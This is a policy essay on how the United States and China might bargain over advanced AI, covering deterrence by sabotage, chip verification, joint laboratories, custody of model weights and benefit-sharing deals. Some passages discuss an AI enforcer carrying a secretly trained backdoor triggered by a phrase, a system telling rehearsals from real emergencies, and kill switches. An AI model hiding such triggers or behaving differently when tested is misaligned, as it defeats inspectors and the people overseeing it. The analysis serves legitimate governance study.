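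The two powers would therefore have to keep each step small. Powell discusses a model in which states bargain over territory that itself brings military strength. As long as each small concession changes the balance only slightly, the states never fight. War becomes a danger when a small gain in ground, such as a mountain pass, produces a jump in power. Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large, at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that war would destroy. If that share is a fifth, the threshold is again 25 points. For AI, this suggests expanding computing power in fixed increments, with a round of inspections between them. However, no schedule can rule out an unexpected improvement in algorithms, which could produce a similar jump.

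Fearon also suggests that a rising state can give its rival less reason to attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. He interprets the "compensation" of classical balance-of-power diplomacy in this way. A country that had pulled ahead in AI could hand over chips or share its algorithms until it restored the balance the treaty required. If the United States were ahead, it would have to reverse its policy of restricting exports of advanced chips.

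The precedent for this is nuclear arms control. Under the SALT and START treaties, Washington and Moscow limited their arsenals and checked each other's compliance with satellites and on-site inspections. It helped that missile silos are large and take a long time to build, and that both sides had so many warheads that hiding a few dozen would not have decided a war. Moorhouse concedes that a country might secretly amass the technology for a breakaway. An intelligence explosion would also make any delay in detecting this matter more. If a century of progress takes ten years, a country that cheats undetected for three months gains two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

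### Staying vulnerable on purpose

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles because a country that could shoot down its rival's missiles could attack without fearing retaliation. Drawing on this example, Moorhouse suggests that the two powers might each leave the other a way to disable their most advanced AI systems, so that either would need a much larger lead to gain from breaking the agreement.

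*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) develops a version of this idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals stop the project before it succeeds. Their options range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and then to broader hostilities. Each government expects this response, which should deter it from making such a bid.

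The thresholds suggest that sabotage might not need to be very reliable to deter cheating. If a government would otherwise have a 98% chance of cheating successfully, a rival that can ruin one attempt in ten lowers that chance to about 88%, which is too low for a government with logarithmic utility. A government with linear utility would still cheat until its rival could ruin nearly half of all attempts. Both calculations assume that sabotage ruins the attempt, and critics have focused on that assumption.

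*Refining MAIM*, part of a series of personal views from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. It argues that sabotage would mostly cause delay, because developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke Iranian centrifuges, probably reached only 11% of the machines it could have hit, and AI hardware is spread over many sites and operators. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace. A rival who can impose only delay might have to threaten attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but is unlikely to stop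 it for good, and that if developers hardened their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

Knowing when to strike is harder still. Hendrycks has offered fully automated AI research, carried out by thousands of AI systems, as an example of a red line. MIRI objects that this line comes very late, when little time might remain to respond, and that automation increases gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. A government would also have to judge this from abroad. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's inventors admit. The inventors expect the threat of sabotage to get rivals to agree to inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, since a government needs the inspections to know when its threat applies.

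Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because no superpower would let a rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. They see the remaining choice as whether to adopt stabilising measures that turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a prediction, but it is a weaker reason to base a treaty on MAIM, since governments might well attempt sabotage and fail.

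A treaty would reduce the difficulty, because the parties could agree on inspections in advance and place their largest projects at known sites. MIRI would move the red line back to chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to watch. But the parties would need to be careful about what they left exposed to attack. In the Cold War, cities were vulnerable while the forces that could retaliate were hard to destroy. The United States and the Soviet Union endorsed this principle in a 1990 joint statement that gave priority to "highly survivable systems" to remove the incentive for a first nuclear strike. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, fear that superintelligence would undermine this principle. For AI, the data centres would have to stay vulnerable, and the weapons aimed at them would have to be able to survive an attack. If a surprise attack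 could destroy both, each side would want to strike first, as in Powell's analysis of first-strike advantages.

### Treaties with an end date

Two governments that can't enforce a permanent division might manage a temporary one. Moorhouse suggests that they first divide only the resources that will be useful within, say, 20 years, and commit to negotiating the rest near the end of that term. This limits the damage if the deal is a mistake. It may also suit leaders who don't know how their country's values will change, or who don't yet trust the AI systems advising them.

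Unfortunately, an end date gives both sides something to prepare for. In the repeated game above, a government in the final year gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying, and has no later cooperation to lose. Both sides can foresee this, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the day they signed the deal. Real governments seldom reason so exactly, and they expect to go on dealing with each other after any one treaty. Moorhouse has the more modest worry that each side may race to improve its position for the new talks as expiry approaches, and that the original deal may break down before those talks begin.

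The new terms will also reflect the power each side holds by then. If the odds have moved to 99 to 1, the stronger country will want at least 91% of everything that follows, and its rival will have gained little more than 20 years of security. A rival that expects this has the reason Fearon describes to act before the term ends.

Negotiators could try a rolling term, which both governments renew every year so that it always has 20 years left to run. A government that refused to renew would then give 20 years' notice. The notice would help only if it were longer than a breakaway would take. Calendar years may be the wrong unit, because at the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely, 20 years could bring two centuries' worth of progress. Tying renewals to measured capabilities might work better, if the two sides could agree on how to measure them.

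### What inspectors can check

Growing in step, staying vulnerable and renewing on schedule all require verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping the terms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could verify compliance by a well-resourced state that was trying to cheat. It considers three tasks: finding AI chips, checking that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine.

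Governments could begin locating chips almost at once. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A less intrusive method would verify each chip's rough location from how quickly it responds to signals from servers around the world, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for hidden data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and many small sites can now train a model together.

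Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could log its work and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the log, but they would need a computing facility that both countries trusted with their secrets. Limiting the connections between chips looks more practical. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions with a finished model does. Inspectors could allow chips to communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly with anything outside the group. This would require minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

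Another option is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip, an approach called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work the owner had declared, or block connections to other chips. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone interfered. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to need years of research. Whistleblowers and staff interviews, by contrast, need no new technology and have a long history in arms control.

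Verification has serious gaps. Someone could cheat by spreading a training run over sites with a few thousand chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor quite small facilities. A chip count also wouldn't reveal differences in algorithms. If two countries have equal numbers of chips but one has algorithms three times as efficient, that country has in effect three times the computing power. By July 2026, researchers had also not solved the wider problem of evaluation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure and methods of checking that a system works as specified among the priorities for future research.

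Inspections also create a security risk. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it weakens the inspected country. This is easiest when a military technology looks different from its civilian counterpart and has little connection with the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but argue that a project to build superintelligence could meet both, since it would stand out and nothing would yet depend on it. They are arguing for a ban on such projects, whereas a treaty that keeps two countries in balance has to monitor AI in factories, research laboratories and armed forces, where inspections reveal the most.

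Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough, because they regard the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With those numbers, a government should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too.

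But this result holds only if the governments see little value in winning, as they do here because they believe a race brings risks of war, loss of control and tyranny at home. If racing alone were worth 12, a government would prefer to race even if it were sure its rival would hold back, and only the fear of detection and punishment could stop it. The same is true in Moorhouse's model once victory is nearly certain, because the winner doubles its share. A division of resources therefore needs stricter inspection than a ban on something both governments already fear.

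### AI systems that bind their makers

If a government cannot trust its rival's future leaders, it might trust a machine that those leaders cannot overrule. Moorhouse proposes that each country could give AI systems authority to retaliate against a breach, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. This resembles the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for launching a nuclear counterattack after the leadership had died, but an AI system could answer a small violation with a small response. Countries could also bind themselves more directly by giving AI systems the power to damage them if they broke the treaty. In the model, a device that would destroy half of a cheat's winnings removes the temptation to cheat, whatever the odds of success, because even a successful breach would leave the cheat with only the 5,000 units it already had.

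A government planning a breach would try to disconnect the device first. Its rival would need proof that this was impossible, and also that the device wouldn't fire by mistake. Scher and Thiergart consider a milder version, in which the AI systems that do much of a country's intellectual work refuse to help violate international agreements. A government that cheated would then lose the help of the AI systems that had become its best researchers and engineers. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of serious effort could probably produce this behaviour in the AI systems of 2024. They warn that producing it in much more capable systems might be as hard as the general alignment problem, which is to make advanced AI reliably do what people intend.

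An inspector who miscounts the chips in a warehouse can count again next month, but one who certifies that an AI system would turn against its own makers is predicting its behaviour in an emergency that has never happened. A rehearsal may not settle the question, because the system might be able to tell it from a real emergency. The inspector could also examine the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, and still not know what it would do. A dishonest developer could, for example, have secretly trained the system to make an exception for instructions containing a particular phrase.

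Some tools for checking hardware help a little. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved, without revealing either party's secrets to the other. It could confirm that the model in service is the one inspectors tested. But if the tests missed the hidden exception, the model in service would contain it too. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state.

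### A shared enforcer

The two powers could instead build the enforcer together. Moorhouse imagines an impartial military force, run by jointly designed AI systems and strong enough to stop either country from breaking the treaty. In the past, governments would have had a very strong incentive to capture a world police force, because it would have given them power over every other country. He suggests that AI systems could make such a force safer, because designers might be able to make the systems' motives tamper-proof and open to inspection.

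If one machine enforced the treaty, the whole problem of trust would depend on that machine. An enforcer that secretly served China would give China the decisive strategic advantage that the treaty exists to prevent. The confidence the United States would need depends on its chance of winning the race and its attitude to risk. For example, assume it would receive 5,000 units if the enforcer was honest and 1 unit if it was not. With logarithmic utility and a 50% chance of winning the race, it should accept the enforcer if it was at least 54% confident of the enforcer's honesty. It would need 87% confidence if its chance of winning was 80%, and 97% if its chance was 90%. A risk-neutral government would want to be nearly certain even with a 50% chance of winning.

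These figures are lower than one might expect because racing is so dangerous in the model. They also show why the leading power would be harder to persuade. They don't account for the possibility that the enforcer is loyal to nobody, which would be an irreversible disaster for both countries.

Gradual merging would avoid staking everything on one decision. The two countries could centralise functions they both perform and come to depend on each other. Moorhouse cites the European Union, whose members merged their trade policy, their competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make conflict less thinkable. A joint AI laboratory would apply the same idea more directly. Each step could be small enough to leave the balance of power nearly unchanged, and the more functions a country had handed over, the more it would lose by breaking away. However, European integration took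 decades, and the countries involved could not expect to replace a lost partner within months. Advanced AI might allow the United States or China to do so, and dependence would then restrain them less and less.

### Leaving the bargain to the AI systems

A more hopeful argument is that the AI systems themselves would find and enforce agreements that human diplomats can't. Two countries' systems could train a successor together, examine each other's weights and keep the new system in joint custody. The systems could inspect military secrets and report only whether a party was complying, which would also help with private information, Fearon's other obstacle. Political leaders wouldn't have to follow every detail. By then they might already rely on AI to run much of their economy and armed forces, so accepting its advice on a treaty would be a smaller step than it seems today.

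Supporters of this view don't need the checks to be perfect, because a settlement only has to be better than the alternative. That standard can be easy to meet when the odds are even, as the 54% figure shows. The parties could also start with small agreements and build up to larger ones as they gained confidence.

Timing is a problem because AI systems good enough to design such a settlement may arrive when one country is close to winning, and that country may then want most of the total or no settlement at all. An agreement offers the largest gains earlier, when the odds are uncertain, but the tools for enforcing it are weakest then, and nobody will have seen an AI enforcer operate under pressure. Moorhouse acknowledges that early mechanisms would be relatively untested and that leaders might find the best ones too strange to accept. He is still "more hopeful than not" that some mixture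 of mechanisms could work, and notes that two parties can rationally sign an attractive deal that might later fail.

His optimism seems reasonable for a first agreement that doesn't try to settle the future. Inspectors could count chips now, and limits on how the chips are connected might follow fairly soon. Together, these measures would support a rule that neither country's computing power may outgrow the other's. The rule could hold as long as no single breach was likely to be decisive. It would be under most strain if an intelligence explosion began, so the two countries would have to use the years before that to test a stronger agreement.

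That work takes time whatever diplomats decide. Scher and Thiergart's list of things to start early includes registers of existing chips, data centres that both sides trust, FlexHEG processors and better protection against the theft of model weights. Washington and Beijing could begin all of this before agreeing what share each should get.

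## A jointly owned AI project

The United States and China could build their most advanced AI together, rather than race and divide the proceeds, so that neither had a lead to exploit. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading company from each country into one laboratory backed by both governments. Its example is a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek, nicknamed OpenSeek. Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib teaches law at the University of Houston.

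They first consider two simpler ideas, giving up frontier AI and sharing models. They think neither government would give up frontier AI, because it would also lose the cures and economic growth that AI might have brought, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles under nuclear arms control can spend the money on schools. The leader could instead share its models, since a finished model costs almost nothing to copy, but each country would suspect the other of sharing an inferior model and keeping a better one secret. A joint laboratory deals with this suspicion as long as its models are the best in the world, because a country that already has the best model has little to fear from one its rival might be hiding.

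### The terms

The merged laboratory would pool the two companies' staff, knowledge and intellectual property. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, so that it could pay the highest salaries and buy the most chips. Companies usually try to stop researchers from leaking ideas to competitors, but leaks between American and Chinese colleagues would help here because the aim is for both countries to advance together.

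The laboratory would train one base model and then fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) into an American and a Chinese version. Both would start with the same capabilities, but neither government would have to use a model built around the other's politics and values.

The two countries would also split roughly equally the inference compute, which is the computing power that runs finished models. Having the same model would do little to reassure a country that could run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs.

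In an earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggested having American and Chinese co-chief executives and giving the two governments equal control and, through taxes, equal shares of the profits.

### Why the two might stop racing

That article compares the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner half a mile from the finish might reasonably race an opponent who is ten miles from it, but two runners at the same starting line should agree to cancel the race. This fits Moorhouse's model, where the surplus from a deal is largest when both sides are equally likely to win.

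Goldstein and Salib also consider a race in which each extra step of lead is worth more than the one before, as might happen if AI speeds up AI research. They argue that evenly matched rivals then gain little from a small investment, because the other side can match it. This argument is less convincing, because if a small lead can grow by itself, being first to get one is extremely valuable, and evenly matched rivals may have the strongest reason to race as fast as they can. Close odds make cancelling the race more attractive, but they don't slow it if cancelling is impossible.

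The laboratory would reduce what a country could gain by leaving. A secret project would have to overtake the pooled talent of both countries, while a government that stayed would receive the frontier model anyway. Access to that model would be a reason to stay, which partly answers Friedman's objection to a different US–China plan. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he argues that monitoring can expose a breach but cannot give a government a reason to stay in a deal as technology and leaders change.

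But keeping the laboratory's models the best would be hard. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly two and a half times as much as all of China. If Google overtook the joint laboratory, the United States would have a national lead again, and Beijing might conclude that the laboratory had been a decoy. Goldstein and Salib do not propose banning private competitors. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project led by the United States and its allies in which members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations.

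Goldstein and Salib respond to the worry about secret projects by arguing that the most powerful systems will probably need large, conspicuous industrial sites. They cite the inspections under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, but acknowledge that those inspections later broke down. They also think inspectors would only need to look for models that might outperform the laboratory's own.

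Yet the laboratory would make a secret project easier to start. Its staff would know the best methods, and a country that fine-tuned its own version of the laboratory's AI would need the weights. The country could then continue training that AI, using thousands of copies of it as researchers. Expulsion would be a mild punishment, because nobody could take back the country's copy of the weights. In Moorhouse's model, a mild punishment can make cheating worthwhile even when it will probably fail.

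### Who would hold the weights

The more freely each of the two governments can use the shared model, the more easily it can develop the model in secret. If they instead lock the weights away at one site, the host can seize them.

| Custody of the weights | Secret further training | If the host seizes the site |
|---|---|---|
| Each country has a full copy | Easy | The other keeps the current model but loses the chips and staff there |
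| The laboratory keeps the only copy | Requires theft | The host gets everything |
| Each country holds an encrypted part | Requires both parts, or theft while the model is running | The host cannot decrypt the stored weights alone |

Goldstein and Salib don't say where the laboratory would be or who would guard it. Forethought's design, which is for a project among allies, includes safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the data centres once the project has built AGI. Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted.

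With two members, a two-thirds rule means that both must agree. Either government could therefore cut the other off from a model that its hospitals and banks relied on. A kill switch has the same drawback, and it would not delete a copy that someone had already taken elsewhere. Encryption is weakest when the model is in use, because the host then has physical access to the chips running it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing detailed plans for handling theft of the model weights, threats of military action and power grabs by insiders. In a laboratory owned jointly by the United States and China, one of the owners might be the party most likely to steal the weights.

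### Splitting the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. On those figures, an equal split would require the United States to transfer about 43% of its hardware to China, which would roughly quadruple China's stock.

One transfer would not be enough, either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. The United States would have to allow chip exports to China every year, the opposite of its present policy. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) opposes even much smaller sales. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Even that many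 chips would leave China far short of an equal share.

Inspectors could probably check a rough split of AI chips between the United States and China. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If each country had about eight million chips, a hidden million would give one of them an advantage of about an eighth, which wouldn't upset the balance. But a million chips could matter a great deal in a secret training project. A site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult to hide, but inspectors couldn't rule one out completely.

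The starting count would be disputed too. Chinese officials would have to declare chips they were not supposed to have. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's total computing power.

Checking how each side used its share would be harder than counting chips, because chips that run a model can also train its successor. Inspectors could add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. But Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations might have used 1.5 × 10^25. A cheat could disguise secret work as such repetition. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is fairly optimistic that rules for data centres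 could be verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort to build and install the equipment.

### Projects that leave China out

The laboratory seems to have drawn little direct criticism in print. Other writers have mostly proposed less equal arrangements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares projects run by companies, by single governments and by the United States with its allies. Other countries might see a national project as a threat. An allied project would be better able to reassure them, though its feasibility is uncertain.

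Forethought's allied project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that countries set up to own a global satellite communications system. Its founders would be the five English-speaking countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Together they would have just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, so China could not block one even if it bought all of the 23% on offer to later members.

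Beijing might still prefer a minority share to losing a race. On Moorhouse's numbers, a country with a 10% chance of winning should accept a share far below 23%. But Beijing would need to believe that the majority would keep paying. A shareholder with no veto, no copy of the weights and no chips of its own would have little protection.

The US policy debate is about much smaller steps. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the official talks to exchanging technical practices, without negotiating over export controls or access to American models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would use the talks to write joint guidelines and prepare for verification, while the United States extends its lead in AI.

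A joint project could build on some existing cooperation. China has been the largest source of research collaborators for American scientists since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), and some American firms have run joint ventures there. But sharing technology that each side fears the other will use against it would be a much larger step than collaborating on civilian research.

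### Agreeing on aims before deployment

Under both versions of Goldstein and Salib's model, the governments don't have to agree on what AI should be for. An earlier proposal, from 2022, addressed that question directly. In its scenario, called the rival AI deployment problem, a state has strong evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state could accept the deployment, threaten the rival with sanctions, sabotage or military strikes, or seek an agreement before the rival deploys it.

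Under the proposed agreement's two main clauses, nobody would deploy the system until its developers could prove that it was aligned, and the major states would settle which uses and goals were acceptable. Agreement looked easy on medical research and clean energy but impossible on promoting a narrow ideology. Many uses fell between these extremes, such as research in fundamental physics, which might produce new energy sources or new weapons, and even asteroid deflection, which could have military uses.

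The 2022 proposal called this negotiation a "Short Reflection", after the Long Reflection, an idea from MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord that humanity should think carefully about its values before making irreversible choices about the future. The shorter version would settle only what states had to decide before deployment. States could carry it out through one central project, like the International Space Station, or by monitoring each other's national projects, which the proposal described as more likely.

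This agreement would come much later than Moorhouse's, with two years left, and the leader would already know it was ahead when it bargained. A reader replied that the leader's strongest reason to accept limits would be a credible threat of invasion. That makes the 2022 proposal closer to deterrence than to insurance, and such threats could start a war.

### One superintelligence for both countries

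In March 2026, a user called OscarD made a more ambitious proposal on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In a comment on Forethought's summary of Moorhouse's essay, OscarD suggested that the United States and China jointly build a single superintelligence aimed at "the good". A single system could avoid the fighting, threats and wasteful scramble for resources that might occur if two powers expanded into space.

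In the simpler version, the system would work like a parliament in which American and Chinese values each had guaranteed influence. OscarD thinks one agent weighing several moral views could find compromises more easily than two separate agents. In the version OscarD prefers, the governments would agree on some moral principles or a method of reflection, compile a curriculum of Western and Chinese texts, and let the system act on its own conclusions. Each government presumably believes its values are right, so each would expect the system to agree with it eventually. Both could then expect to gain more than they would from any fixed division.

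Moorhouse's logarithm suggests otherwise. Suppose each government is 80% confident that reflection would vindicate it, and that the vindicated side effectively gets all 10,000 units and the other gets 1. That gamble is worth 1,585 units to each government, which is more than racing at even odds (100) but less than an even split (5,000). A government would have to be more than 92.5% confident to prefer reflection to the even split. If the disappointed side were guaranteed a tenth of the resources, however, the same gamble would be worth about 5,800 units, more than the even split. Cautious governments should therefore want to combine OscarD's two versions by guaranteeing each government a minimum share and letting reflection decide the rest.

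OscarD also argues that the proposal solves the enforcement problem. Two powers that divided the future might need a jointly built AI to enforce the division anyway. If they can build one that both trust, they could have it pursue their shared aims directly. Neither country would then hold a separate share from which to attack the other.

This would remove the problem only after the system took control. During construction, both governments would still have to check for secret rival projects and hidden loyalties. Early versions would also show them what moral conclusions the system was likely to reach. Whichever government expected to dislike those conclusions would then want to leave, and its rival would not yet have a superintelligence to stop it.

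A superintelligence that pursues the good is also harder to check than one that polices a treaty. If it reached a moral conclusion that surprised everyone, people might not be able to tell whether it had made a mistake or reasoned better than they had.

Making a jointly owned AI system proof against defection would also make its mistakes hard to correct. If the two governments acted independently, one might avoid the other's error, but as joint owners they would share it. The system could have an off switch, but if either government could use it alone, the side that disliked the results could end the agreement. If both had to consent, the side that benefited could refuse.

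OscarD accepts that the idea is far outside what politicians would consider today, but doubts that it is much less feasible than Moorhouse's treaties. Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely, and that they could decide on its aims afterwards.

The choice between these positions depends on how long a pause could last. Suppose a joint system built now had a 60% chance of working and giving each side 5,000 units, and a pause would raise that chance to 90%. If the pause collapsed, the countries would race with equal chances of winning, and the chance of failure would be 40%, the same as if they built now. If failure counts as 1 unit, the pause would be the better choice if it had at least a 48% chance of holding. Governments that considered losing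 control of AI worse than losing to a rival should accept a pause with an even lower chance of holding.

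## Restraint in exchange for benefits, and a verified slowdown

A country that leads in AI could offer others money, access to its models, military protection or a say in how it uses the technology if they limit the most dangerous kinds of AI development. This would require less of governments than a joint laboratory, because each country would keep its own companies and chips, and they wouldn't have to agree on how to divide future wealth and power.

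Writers on AI governance call the exchange benefit-sharing if it makes the recipient richer or safer but leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, and power-sharing if it also makes the recipient much stronger relative to the leader. For example, paying for another country's electricity grid is benefit-sharing, while handing over the weights of the leader's best model is power-sharing because the recipient could train the model further or use it to design weapons. The categories overlap, since a very large payment that the leader can never take back also gives the recipient power.

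### What a leader could offer

In most proposals, the United States is the leader. It could offer other countries money and resources, from cash payments to their citizens to new infrastructure. It could offer AI in a controlled form, such as a model that does only medical research or a general model one to three generations out of date. If it ran these models on its own servers, it could monitor foreign users, slow them down or cut them off. It could also offer security, for example by extending its nuclear umbrella or sharing defences against biological weapons. Finally, it could offer "seats at the table", letting foreign experts help test American models or advise on when to release them, though a seat with a real vote would be closer to power-sharing.

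Cullen O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace" calls for a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, to regulate advanced AI at home and work together to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Members would receive a share of AI's benefits to make up for the costs of regulation. The name echoes Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

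Exchanging restraint for benefits could be a good bargain for a country with no leading AI company, which gives up little by joining. China would give up much more. If it stopped developing the most advanced AI, it would depend on the United States to keep sharing even after China could no longer catch up. The safest benefits for the United States to offer are those it can withdraw, such as access it can switch off, but that also gives China the least reason to rely on them.

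Governments can make such promises more believable by starting with small promises and keeping them, putting valuable assets in escrow, or proceeding in stages, with China pausing its AI programme but not dismantling it. But none of these measures would restrain a leader that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

### How far behind the other side should be

In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a promise that the leader would want to keep. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear power safely.

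In their model, two countries decide in each period whether to do AI research. Research costs money and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that hurts both countries. The countries split the benefits of discoveries they both know about, while the leader keeps all the benefits of discoveries only it knows about. A discovery brings transformative AI at a point neither country can predict. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

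Under the deal, the laggard stops researching. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either country breaks the terms, they race from then on. The laggard gets discoveries without paying for research, both countries suffer fewer accidents, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first.

In Stafford and Trager's model, a deal is easiest when the leader is far ahead if ordinary AI advances are worth little, or if accidents are so harmful that even a distant leader would share to prevent them. A laggard with little hope of catching up should accept almost any deal. But when ordinary advances are worth more, a deal may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries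 behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing.

In that example, a discovery that both countries have is worth 0.45 per period to each. A period of research lowers the laggard's payoff by 1.25, including expected losses from its own accidents, and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. At the model's discount rate, 0.45 in every later period is worth about 8.6 today, so the expected gain from a period of research is about 3.4. Because this exceeds 1.25, the laggard will keep researching however far behind it falls. A leader far ahead gains 0.45 per period by keeping a discovery to itself, while the laggard's accidents lower its payoff by only 0.25 per period if the deal collapses, so only the fear of losing the race can make it share.

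Surprisingly, reducing the loser's harm from 4 per period to 1 makes the deal impossible whatever the size of the gap, because the leader then has too little to fear from a race.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can be less reliable than sharing technology with it. While the laggard stays out, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and would start racing before the payments ended. The leader foresees that too, so the two may never reach a deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager find that payments fail and sharing succeeds when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Under other conditions, the reverse is true.

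Some deals also survive without good monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it hands one over on a fixed schedule. If by bad luck the leader has nothing new to share when a discovery is due, the deal can collapse, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is cheating.

The main historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed that it should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without the weapons, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected that the draft offered them nothing in return. The superpowers gave way, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised to share peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries have the ability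 to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the bargain. Alliances with nuclear powers also mattered, and some of the research that Stafford and Trager cite finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

Under this deal, a laggard such as China would give up its chance of reaching transformative AI first and receive only discoveries the leader has already used. A government that expected the winner to dominate it, as in Moorhouse's model, would accept only if its odds of winning were already poor. The deal also doesn't slow the leader down. In the example above, a leader researching alone still takes 25 periods on average to reach transformative AI. Nobody knows how many months of a real lead would correspond to a gap of two discoveries.

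### When two rivals would both hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a RAND model of when two equally placed countries would both choose caution. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as an uncontrollable system or a war between great powers.

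The outcome depends on whether the temptation to accelerate alone is greater than the shared danger:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone wins 70% of the time. The left side is then 16. The table shows what one country can expect from each choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (c = 10) | 60 | 34 |
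| Accelerate (c = 10) | 66 | 50 |
| Hold back (c = 25) | 60 | 19 |
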